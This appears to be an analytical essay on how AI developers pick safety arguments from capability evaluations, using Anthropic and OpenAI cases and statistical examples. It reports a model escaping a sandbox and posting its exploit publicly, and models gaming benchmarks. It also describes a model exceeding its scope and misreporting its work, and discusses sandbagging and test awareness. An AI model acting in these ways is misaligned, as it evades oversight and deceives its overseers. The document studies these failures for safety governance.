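If M is 19 times B, the developer needs safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%.

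### Seventeen tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer and its reviewers agree that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50% of a certain kind of proxy task. They give the trained model 40 of these tasks, and it solves 17, or 42.5%. A rule based only on the score would allow the inability argument.

The 40 tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have set, and the model might have done better on others. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for success rates, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

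(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 successes, the interval runs from about 28% to 58%. This includes rates above 50%, so the developer has not shown that the model lacks the ability, but it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous either.

| Tasks solved | 95% interval | What the score supports |
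|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.1% to 48.0% | The model is below the threshold |
| 14 | 22.1% to 50.5% | Neither conclusion |
| 17 | 28.5% to 57.8% | Neither conclusion |
| 26 | 49.5% to 77.9% | Neither conclusion |
| 27 | 52.0% to 79.9% | The model is above the threshold |

The developer can claim inability only if the model scores 13 or lower. With this limit, a model whose true success rate is 50% would pass as harmless only about 2% of the time. Many weaker models would also score above the limit. The developer would have to use the safeguards argument 79% of the time for a model with a true rate of 40%, and 30% of the time for one with a true rate of 30%.

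The rule gives developers a reason to test on more tasks, because doing so would reduce these false alarms. If the model solved 85 of 200 tasks, its score would still be 42.5%, but the interval would end at 49.4%, so the developer could claim inability.

The chance that the model is dangerous, q, depends on what the developer believed before the test as well as on the results, so the interval alone does not give it. If the developer had considered every success rate equally likely, 17 successes would leave a 17% chance that the true rate is above 50%. This is well over the 5% limit, so the cost calculation also favours safeguards. If the developer had forecast a strong model, q would be higher still.

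### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but it assumes that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Suppose they used poor scaffolding and the model solved only 10 tasks. The interval would run from 14% to 40%, and the developer would claim inability. If better scaffolding would have raised the score to 17, that claim would be unjustified, and the formula would not show it. More tasks would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. That seven-task gap is 17.5 percentage points, well below the 29 points that better scaffolding added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems.

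A developer that wants to argue that its model lacks an ability therefore benefits from setting more tasks, but not from trying harder to elicit the ability on each one, so reviewers have to set the required elicitation effort separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to use versions of the model without safety training, fine-tune them at least for basic skills such as using tools, and allow for the scaffolding and expert prompting a realistic attacker could obtain.

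Published intervals can also be too narrow for the purpose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company calculates its intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same problems. This measures how consistent the model is on those problems but not how it would do on different ones, so it can understate the uncertainty when a test has few problems.

### How Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4

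Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic needed an inability argument to keep a model under its baseline safeguards, ASL-2. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold without surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could apply to it. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

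The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4, much like the later CB-1 tier, was the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with CBRN weapons. Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to rule this ability out, so that a low score would show the model lacked it. A few harder tests, usually experiments with people, were meant to show that a model had it.

In one experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42%. Every participant made critical mistakes.

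Anthropic had decided that a model would keep the risk acceptable if it multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and would add significant risk if it multiplied them by 5 or more. Opus 4's figure was 2.53, so on this test Anthropic could have made an inability argument under its written limit. But it considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. That was sensible with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given a figure of 2.86.

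Other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the ability out, a score above 80% counted as evidence for it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. A multiple-choice virology test no longer helped, because even the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored above the average expert.

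Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not found that the model had passed the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below it. Anthropic had largely made this choice before testing Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. Good test results for Opus 4 might still have changed that decision.

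The results mattered more for Sonnet 4, which kept the baseline safeguards. It scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, so neither result ruled the ability out. Sonnet 4 would have needed the stricter safeguards too if each test had to rule out the danger on its own, but Anthropic relied on the evidence as a whole. Sonnet 4 had multiplied scores by only 1.70 in the planning experiment, and Deloitte's red team found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. However, the planning experiment used an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the released model. The company planned more tests and did not expect them to change its decision.

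Anthropic may well have been right about Sonnet 4, but it applied a looser rule than "if you cannot rule it out, assume it." A developer that wants reviewers to be able to check its choice of argument should state in advance whether one worrying result is enough to require safeguards, or how it will weigh that result against reassuring ones.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating for biology

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time an OpenAI safety claim depended on a system's safeguards and not only on its lack of dangerous abilities.

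The test results were ambiguous here too. On a set of virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could set back a person with some experience by months.

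OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but the company believed several together could take a model past it.

Suppose four successive models solve 9, 12, 15 and 18 of the 40 tasks. Each gain of three tasks could easily be due to chance, so a developer that compares each model only with the one before could conclude that every new model is about as safe as the last. But the fourth model solves twice as many tasks as the first, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The developer should compare each model with the threshold, or with the last model for which it made a full inability argument.

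OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, gives the company's main reasoning model the same rating and repeats the statement about the lack of definitive evidence. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* says the company is still "treating" new models as High in biology, and now in cybersecurity too.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help produce agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company planned to add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. In a February post, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this had mostly not happened, because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. The company could often tell that a model was approaching a threshold, but not whether the model had passed it.

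The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people could provide better evidence, but they take so long that by the time they end, the developer has to decide about a newer, stronger model than the one tested.

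Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, reports that more than nine months after the company applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

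In the example with 40 tasks, the zone covers scores from 14 to 26, and adding tasks would shrink it. Anthropic's problem is harder, because more questions of the same kind would measure the model's knowledge more precisely but wouldn't show how much that knowledge helps someone in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours each weekday. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence.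 The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

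So few people finished that we can conclude little from the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

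That interval includes both no benefit and a large one. Its upper end, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had accepted for Opus 4, one of the models participants could use. This doesn't show that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold, because the 2.8 referred to the grades of written plans and the 2.62 to success in the laboratory. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The results might have helped Anthropic judge Opus 4 in May 2025, but they came out in February 2026.

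By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models. Two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, but participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last four days. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because later models and tools are better and people are learning to use them more effectively.

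The trial still helps developers interpret later models' test results. The mid-2025 models did very well on biology tests but did not clearly help novices finish the work, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a newer model would help them. But the trial doesn't show that a newer model is harmless, because that model might give accurate DNA sequences and advice on materials, which the 2025 models often got wrong.

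Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies are consistent, because a person can get much better at planning an experiment without getting much better at carrying it out. A developer with only one of these studies might have judged the models dangerous if it was the computer study and not dangerous if it was the laboratory trial.

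### If you cannot rule it out, assume it

The rule that Anthropic and OpenAI applied lets a developer act without waiting for evidence that may take a year to arrive. It also prevents the developer from treating an inconclusive test as a good result. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's precautionary approach and recommends that other developers adopt it.

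A decision made because a danger could not be ruled out does little to convince others that the danger is real. Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A government that hears "we could not rule it out" about one model after another, and sees no disaster, may reasonably conclude that the company is just being careful. Karnofsky thinks a company that slowed down on its own in this situation would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

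Developers could reduce this problem by publishing both the argument they are using and their estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. In the invented example, the developer would use the safeguards argument and report a 17% chance. If that estimate rose to 40% for the next model and 80% for the one after, outsiders would see the danger growing even though the safeguards stayed the same. "Treating as High" doesn't give them that information. The developer would also have to keep looking for evidence after applying the safeguards, when it has less commercial reason to pay for long trials.

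The rule also depends on having the stricter argument ready. It was ready for Opus 4 because Anthropic had started work on the safeguards early. The policy also required Anthropic to rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes, and it did so. If it had been unable to, it would have had to meet ASL-4, a standard it had not yet defined. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model against state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing development or doing something almost as drastic, and he felt that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund report in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, one reason it gave was this incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been reached.

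The cost formula shows how that pressure works. With ready-made safeguards, B was 1 and M was 19, so the limit was 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and a 17% chance of danger was more than enough to require them. If the only alternative to claiming inability is a long pause, B might rise to 10. The limit then becomes 10/(10 + 19), or about 34%, and the same 17% no longer justifies the stricter choice, even though the model is no safer. The limit rises only because the company has more to lose from caution. Reviewers should therefore agree on the score limit before training, when the developer does not yet know what it stands to lose from that limit. The developer also needs a finished safeguards argument for any threshold that its next model might come so close to that tests couldn't rule out a crossing.

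## Recognising a model that fits none of the prepared arguments

A selection rule can pick only from the arguments a developer has prepared. Sometimes training produces a misfit, a model for which none of those arguments is valid. A score close to a threshold doesn't make a model a misfit if the developer has prepared the stricter argument, because the rule can then use that argument for the model.

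Reviewers may have confirmed beforehand that every test result leads to a branch of the decision tree. The tree will then always return an answer, even when the danger lies in something nobody thought to test. The developer therefore needs to know which signs are reasons to distrust that answer, and the rule has to allow "none of these" as a result.

### What can be missing

| What the developer lacks | Observable sign | Example from 2026 |
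|---|---|---|
| A threshold for the domain | Staff want to restrict the model because of an ability, but cannot name a tier it has reached | Claude Mythos Preview |
| A safeguards standard for the tier | The policy tells the developer to halt, but describes no safeguards that would be enough to continue | GPT-6 Astra |
| Trustworthy test results | The model reaches the top of the tests, cheats on them, or acts differently when it doesn't recognise a test | Mythos Preview's research tests |
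| Acceptable behaviour | The model is about as capable as expected but fails a test of its conduct | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Separation between arguments | A result in one domain disproves an assumption that another domain's argument needs | An early Mythos Preview escaping a sandbox |

Reviewers can check whether the policy lacks a standard for safeguards by reading it before training. The other gaps usually appear only once there is a model to test, and several can apply to the same model.

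### The leap in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Early signs in training had pointed to a very capable model, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February.

Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that most of Anthropic's existing tests could no longer measure its ability. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges the company ran, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description, it scored 83% over 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, scored 67%.

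The gap was wider when the model had to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser. Anthropic turned this task into a formal test, removing the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Opus 4.6 could exploit one of the bugs, unreliably, and Mythos Preview could exploit four. With little human steering, Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in many cases wrote exploits for them.

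In tests by outsiders on simulated networks, an early version completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier frontier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed on another that imitated industrial control systems. It also found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The version Anthropic gave to customers was stronger. Epoch AI notes that it completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time.

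Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and only for defensive security work. Classifiers monitor what these partners do but don't block anything, because defenders also need to find flaws and build exploits. The company plans to block plainly malicious work, such as writing computer worms, and much exploit development on models it releases generally.

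### What the scaling policy covered

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had to address whether the model crossed any thresholds in version 3.1 of that policy, which was in force at the time. It considered known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

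The cyber results are in a separate chapter that doesn't refer to any threshold. This fits the finding in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the model to meet. The company's compliance framework did divide cyber offence into tiers, but the chapter doesn't place the model in any of them.

For all four dangers, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, or that the model had not reached the threshold. The policy's thresholds alone gave no reason to keep the model off the market.

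### How far the leap exceeded the trend

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

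It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. After its release, twenty-one organisations that had used it to secure their software recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks its practical advantage is mostly that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms overall and judges better which flaws matter.

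A developer that had timed its cyber safeguards by the old trend would have been about seven months late. But a better forecast would not have given Anthropic a threshold. If Mythos Preview had been exactly on trend, a later model would have reached the same level by about the end of the year, and the policy would have had the same gap. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model's general abilities did not break the trend, given its much larger size and the time that had passed, but that they had still reached a level at which its hacking skills were frightening. Developers therefore can't rely on a break in the trend to warn them of a missing threshold.

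### Did the policy fail, or did judgement work?

On one reading, the prepared structure missed the main danger. Anthropic had spent years writing thresholds, and none of them covered the most worrying ability of its most capable model.

The other reading is that the company never meant to rely on thresholds alone. Version 3 of the policy gave more weight to an overall assessment of risk and less to whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also concerns only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of break-ins could do great damage without being that severe, so the policy may have deliberately left it to other decisions. Those decisions went well, since Anthropic noticed the danger and restricted the model before the public could use it.

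A cyber threshold written a year earlier might not have helped much either. If Anthropic had tied it to a Cybench score, every strong model would soon have met it, so it would not have distinguished Mythos Preview from weaker models. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and it launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards even though the model met that threshold.

Still, the case looks more like a failure of preparation that good judgement corrected. Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking any rule in its scaling policy. Outsiders also had no standard for judging which partners should get access or what would justify a wider release. One good decision is weak evidence that the next will be good, since the company might make it with a competitor close behind and more money at stake. Anthropic could have reduced this problem and kept the flexibility by agreeing with reviewers that any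 ability that made staff want to restrict a model would count as a misfit, even if no threshold covered it.

### When skill in one domain weakens another argument

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues separately that Mythos Preview is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour, because the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm and the company's monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. The second reason depends on how good the model is at getting around security, so a large increase in hacking skill weakens it even if nobody uses the model to attack a customer.

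One test gave direct evidence of this. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few online services. The model built an exploit that gave it broad internet access, then sent the message. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites.

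The sandbox was separate from the computers that held the model's weights, so the escape did not show that the model could steal its own weights. The outside testers' properly configured sandbox also contained the model. But a developer who had argued that the model cannot leave its test environment would have to withdraw that claim or limit it to environments that had withstood a similar attack. A biological safeguards argument might need the same change if it depends on nobody being able to steal the weights, because a stolen copy of the model could help someone break in elsewhere and steal the next model.

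The leap also weakened a third kind of evidence. Anthropic had partly relied on experience with earlier models, none of which had shown signs of pursuing dangerous goals. It gave this less weight for Mythos Preview because the gap in ability from the previous model was larger than usual. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The argument still held, but Anthropic learned that it was weaker only because someone checked the misalignment case against the cyber results.

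Developers can make this check routine by reviewing every branch's recorded assumptions whenever a model does unexpectedly well in one domain. The sign of a misfit is that the model does something it was assumed to be unable to do, even if testers told it to try.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the failure of behaviour

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

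Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model went beyond what people had asked for without checking back, and showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

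The misfit came from the model's conduct, not from a surprising ability. OpenAI wanted a model that could work for longer without supervision, and a safety argument for such a model depends heavily on how it behaves. One claim OpenAI's framework allows is that a model reliably follows instructions. That claim is false of a model that exceeds its instructions, and users can't easily correct such a model if it also misreports its work. OpenAI could have tried to base its argument on tight permissions and constant monitoring, but these would have defeated much of the new model's purpose.

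The bar worked, since the model fell short of it and OpenAI held the model back. Outsiders can't tell how strict the bar was, because Jain's statement, as IANS reports it, includes neither the scores nor a pass mark.

It is a useful warning sign if a new model behaves worse than the previous one, but a model should not pass just because it behaves better. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model oversteps its instructions half as often as the old one, but each incident does three times the damage because people give it more access. The expected damage is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as high. The pass mark for conduct should therefore become stricter as a model becomes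 more capable or gets more access.

### Tests the model has outgrown

Anthropic used to cite its models' failure on a set of research tasks as evidence that they could not greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview outscored top human performers on all of those tasks, so Anthropic could no longer make that argument. It relied instead on its experience of using the model, and said the model "does not seem close" to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

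The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also conceded that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgement. This is a misfit of evidence, because the inability argument was still available and its conclusion may well have been true, but the test results were no longer enough to justify choosing it.

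The model also cheated in ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a task to make code run faster, it moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't measure. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked every top score. Cheating like this makes a model look more capable than it is, but it also shows that the model can work out how a test is scored.

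### When the model knows it is in a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. It could hide an ability, which would lead the developer to use the inability argument, or it could follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use, which would support a claim that it is trustworthy. The developer would then be applying the selection rule to the model's behaviour in tests, but needs to know how it behaves elsewhere.

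Test evidence fails if a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour and testers cannot correct for the change. Awareness alone does not spoil the evidence, since a model could notice a test and act as it always does. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to do so. This makes the problem more worrying, because a model with that skill needs only a reason to use it and a way to tell when it is being tested.

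The simplest way to check whether a model is aware of its situation is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for awareness it did not put into words, and tried suppressing the internal representations of that awareness. The company had reason not to trust the written reasoning alone, because late in its evaluations it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of overestimating the reliability of monitoring a model's reasoning, and of underestimating the model's abilities.

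This finding is a reason not to pass a model just because it rarely says it is being tested. Fewer mentions are reassuring only if the model notices tests less often. Mentions would also fall if the model noticed tests just as often but stopped writing it down, which would leave the problem unchanged.

A better check compares the model's behaviour in ordinary tests with its behaviour when researchers suppress signs of test awareness. Suppose a model is allowed to exceed its permissions in at most 3% of tasks, and it does so in 2% of ordinary tests but 6% of tests with suppression. The second figure is over the limit, so the developer should not use the 2% to support any argument. Suppression could also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways, so 6% may not be its true rate. The developer would need a more realistic test, or records of real use, to find the true rate.

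Awareness can weaken the stricter arguments as well as the inability argument. A safeguards argument already assumes that the model can help cause harm, so hidden ability weakens it less, but it may still rely on tests showing that the model does not evade its monitors. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic considers a model that avoids being caught by behaving well for months, even after release. Good behaviour would then be insufficient evidence of good intentions. The company thinks this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because they could not have reliably hidden bad intentions, and it does not believe Mythos Preview is deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. This reasoning relies on an inability claim, which the company will have to test again for each stronger model.

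Some checks also have to happen before staff use the model, since a misaligned model could do damage inside the company. Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review, and OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to its safety overview. A short review leaves little time to find out whether good behaviour depended on the model detecting that it was under review.

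### The odds of a misfit

Even a small chance of a misfit in each domain adds up. Suppose a developer tracks five domains and the chance of a misfit in each is 10%. If the domains are independent, the chance that all five prepared arguments work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance of at least one misfit is therefore:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Misfits in different domains are unlikely to be independent, because a better training method can raise a model's abilities in all of them, and a model's awareness that it is being tested can spoil every result at once. In the next table, the chance of a misfit in each domain stays at 10%, and only the relationship between the misfits changes. In the third row, there is a 5% chance of a shared cause that produces misfits in all five domains, and the rest of each domain's risk is independent.

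| Relation between domains | At least one misfit | Misfits in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one misfit at a time | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half the risk comes from a shared cause | 28% | 5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

The average number of misfits per model is 0.5 in every row, but this sort of dependence makes a model less likely to have any misfits and makes the outcome much worse when it does. If the domains are independent, the developer will most likely have no misfits, and otherwise will usually have only one argument to repair. A shared cause gives the developer a one in twenty chance of having no working argument, 5,000 times the chance under independence.

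A model's skills in one domain can undermine the safety argument for another. It might fit its cyber branch perfectly and still be able to break the security that the biological argument relies on. If there is a 10% chance of such a conflict, independent of the rest, there are six ways to get a misfit instead of five, and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

The 10% is invented, and the public cases can't provide a real rate. Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra all lacked a prepared argument of some kind within six months of each other, which suggests that misfits are not rare, but nobody has counted the models and domains in which the prepared arguments worked. A developer could make that count from its own records. If it had to abandon or rewrite 3 of its last 30 arguments after testing, 10% would be a reasonable starting estimate, though low for a model that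 is a bigger jump than usual. At that rate, a developer that trains three models has a 79% chance of meeting at least one misfit, assuming misfits are independent across models and domains.

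## Fallback rules for a model without a prepared argument

When a trained model fits none of the prepared arguments, the developer has to decide immediately what to do with it. Staff may already be using the model, its weights are on the company's servers, and a release date may be close. With a fallback rule, the developer decides in advance how to respond. The rule can be to halt work on the model, treat it as belonging to a stricter tier, limit who may use it, add temporary protections, or hand the decision to someone else.

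| Rule | Main cost | Who can end it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt until a standard exists | Idle computers and a delay of unknown length | Whoever writes the standard, usually the developer | Nobody can steal the stored model, and the new standard will be enough |
| Apply the next stricter tier | Safeguards that may prove unnecessary | The developer, by showing that the model belongs lower | Those safeguards work against this model's particular danger |
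| Restrict access | Lost sales, and lost benefits for everyone left out | The developer, by admitting more users | The chosen users are trustworthy, and the model won't cause harm by itself |
| Interim measures | Usually less than a halt | Company officers | The substitute protects as well as the missing standard would |
| Refer the case | Waiting, and showing secrets to outsiders | The reviewer or regulator | The outsider has criteria to judge by |

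A halt comes closest to needing no argument, but the developer has to decide whether it covers testing. Stopping tests would prevent anyone from gathering evidence for a new standard, but continuing them can cause harm, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in that test were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target the company.

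Moving up a tier works well for a model whose score is close to a threshold, but it often fails for a model that fits none of the prepared arguments. Claude Mythos Preview could not move up a cyber tier because Anthropic's scaling policy had none, and GPT-6 Astra may already have been in OpenAI's highest tier. A stricter tier can also contain the wrong protections. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and better filters against malicious users would have done little to prevent that.

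Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but the developer still needs a reason to trust the users who have access. Attackers can also take over a trusted customer's account, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists as a threat. Restricting customer access also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company.

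Anthropic's scaling policy before 2026 allowed interim measures when a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not put them in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a faster or simpler measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and with a separate trust that appoints some of the directors. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic was to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

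This rule is sensible when a standard has been defined but not implemented in time, but it works much less well when the standard hasn't been defined. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, so its officers could not have shown that a substitute gave "the same" assurance without first writing at least part of the missing argument.

Of these rules, only referral takes the decision away from people who gain from a release. OpenAI supports a version of it. In October it asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. It also wants international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But a reviewer without criteria is in the same position as the developer. The rule also needs a default for the waiting period, or the model stays in use during the review. The EU code supplies such a default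 but leaves the decision to the provider.

All five rules therefore depend on some claim about the model while it is on hold. A developer can prepare most of this "holding argument" before training, because it concerns the company more than the model. The argument has to establish who can run the model, which networks the model can reach, and how quickly staff can stop the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of picking up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour after the system noticed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out the company's later practice. According to a Japanese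 news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other kinds of warning, someone must first decide to stop, and OpenAI can then stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction.

### GPT-6 Astra from July to September

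GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public test of a halt rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. OpenAI's framework had no safeguards standard for that tier and required the company to halt further development until it had specified one.

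| Date | Finding or decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI tightens its research security | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some training for Astra | Other research and work on products |
| 7 August | Critical capability cannot be ruled out | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Benchmarking, and Astra work that met them |
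| 18 August | OpenAI promises to revise its framework | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | New requirements are in place for the largest run | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | The same experimental runs | Preparation for release |
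| 3 September | Public release | General access to the most advanced cyber abilities | Limited access for testers and defenders |

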